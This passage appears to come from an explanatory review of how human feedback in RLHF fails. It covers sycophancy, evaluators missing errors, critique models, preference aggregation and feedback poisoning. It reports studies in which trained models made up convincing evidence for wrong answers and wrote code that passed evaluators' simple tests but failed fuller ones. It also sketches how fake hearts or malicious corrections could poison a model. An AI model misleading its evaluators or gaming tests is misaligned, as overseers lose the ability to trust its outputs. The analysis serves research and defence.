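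Asking the same users for critiques or corrections would not obviously reduce sycophancy. Someone who wants approval can write "You should be on my side" or delete the sentence that disagrees, and training on either would push the model toward agreeing with them. A critique from someone else may help more. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and an outside critic could point that out. But neither they nor Williams and colleagues tested whether critiques or corrections reduce sycophancy, since the first study asked for ratings and the second used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

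### When a judge can't see the error

People can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with real evaluators. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

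For the story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on general preference comparisons. For the programs, the team rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how evaluators checked code. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
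|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. On story questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on simple tests. One program passed every test evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

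A later re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy often couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

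The re-analysis repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer policy model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the story was cut again, the policy learned little beyond guessing, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the cuts, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts can't fully explain the original result. The re-analysis covered only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the tests with people.

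The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that well-run RLHF makes models misleading, but it shows what can happen when training rewards persuasive answers without checking them against the evidence. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, a model rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

### Helping people find errors

A reward model can only learn about mistakes that its human judges notice. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and recorded what they had changed, so they had a known error to look for when they ranked critiques. OpenAI then used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

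People preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, but the models invented more bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone and reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone.

The team also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one annotator had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but didn't train one to test this.

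Help from a model can also make people less careful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

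The team then gave people different kinds of help with these difficult sentences. The table shows how often individuals were right when the AI's verdict was correct and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |

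Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. With this help and majority voting, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. By a later test, the same pool of people had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

Another approach is to show a judge arguments for opposing answers. Jain and colleagues tried a one-turn debate of this kind and found no significant improvement. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings. This matters because models now supply much of the feedback used in training.

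The problem may grow as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, though these models are also better critics. It also describes a study in which four oversight methods all became less successful as the system under review grew stronger.

Critiques and corrections don't remove this limit, because nobody can explain or fix an error they haven't noticed. Human contractors missed many inserted bugs even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But other people can check the claims in a critique, whereas a comparison doesn't show why a person chose an answer. Developers can also test whether a critique leads to a better answer. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators had to write critiques that led a model to the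 final video description, which encouraged them to write accurate, complete and specific critiques.

Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether an answer was correct. They left open whether more detailed feedback would make people harder to mislead.

### When users want different things

Majority voting improved fact-checking because some individual mistakes cancelled out, but it doesn't help in the same way when people disagree about what they want. Even for factual work, experts can disagree about how much weight to give evidence, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out.

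Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A reward model trained on their comparisons would score short answers about 0.41 points higher. If the starting policy wrote each kind half the time, RLHF with β at 0.1 would make 98% of its answers short. The reward model would have predicted the comparisons correctly, but most users who prefer detailed answers would no longer get them.

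People who vote most often can also outweigh everyone else. If the 40% of users who want detail vote three times as often as the others, they cast two-thirds of the votes, and the same training produces almost only detailed answers. Giving each user equal total weight would restore the 60–40 split among those who vote, but it wouldn't show what users who don't vote want.

Giving different users different answers would address the disagreement more directly. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised a choice of personalities and said it was exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback on the default, but it did not report measuring the effect of either. Jin and colleagues used summaries of each user's tastes for the same purpose, but their results don't isolate the summaries' effect.

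Critiques and corrections could help because they can show why a user was dissatisfied. If a model explains tides, the reply "The Moon matters more than the Sun" applies to everyone who asks about them, while "This is for ten-year-olds" applies only to one user's class. A thumbs down could mean either. Software still has to separate general complaints from personal ones, which is hard because users' replies are often noisy.

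### Deliberate poisoning

Some people may give false feedback to change how a model behaves for others. Rare signals such as hearts make this easier. Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers, of which 10,000 recommend a certain product, and users add hearts to 0.1% of answers, whether or not they recommend it. The recommendations would get about ten hearts. If 100 accounts each added ten more, the recommendations would have about 1,010 hearts, a rate of about 10%. A reward model would learn that users were about 100 times as likely to love an answer if it recommended the product.

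Counting only one heart per account would cut the rate to 1.1%, still 11 times normal, and the attacker could open more accounts. KTO's resistance to mistaken votes doesn't help at the start of training, when the policy hasn't yet moved in either direction.

Williams and colleagues suggest that attackers could also use feedback to train a model to behave harmfully only towards users with a particular profile, perhaps through stored memories. Their experiments produced a similar pattern without an attacker, but they didn't test deliberate poisoning.

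Attackers may be able to do more harm with corrections than with votes. A vote can only favour something the model has already written, whereas a correction can contain any text the attacker chooses, such as a false claim or a link to a harmful website, and imitation trains the model to reproduce it. A malicious critique can have a similar effect if a refinement model follows it. However, reviewers can inspect the content of written feedback, while a dishonest thumbs up looks the same as an honest one.
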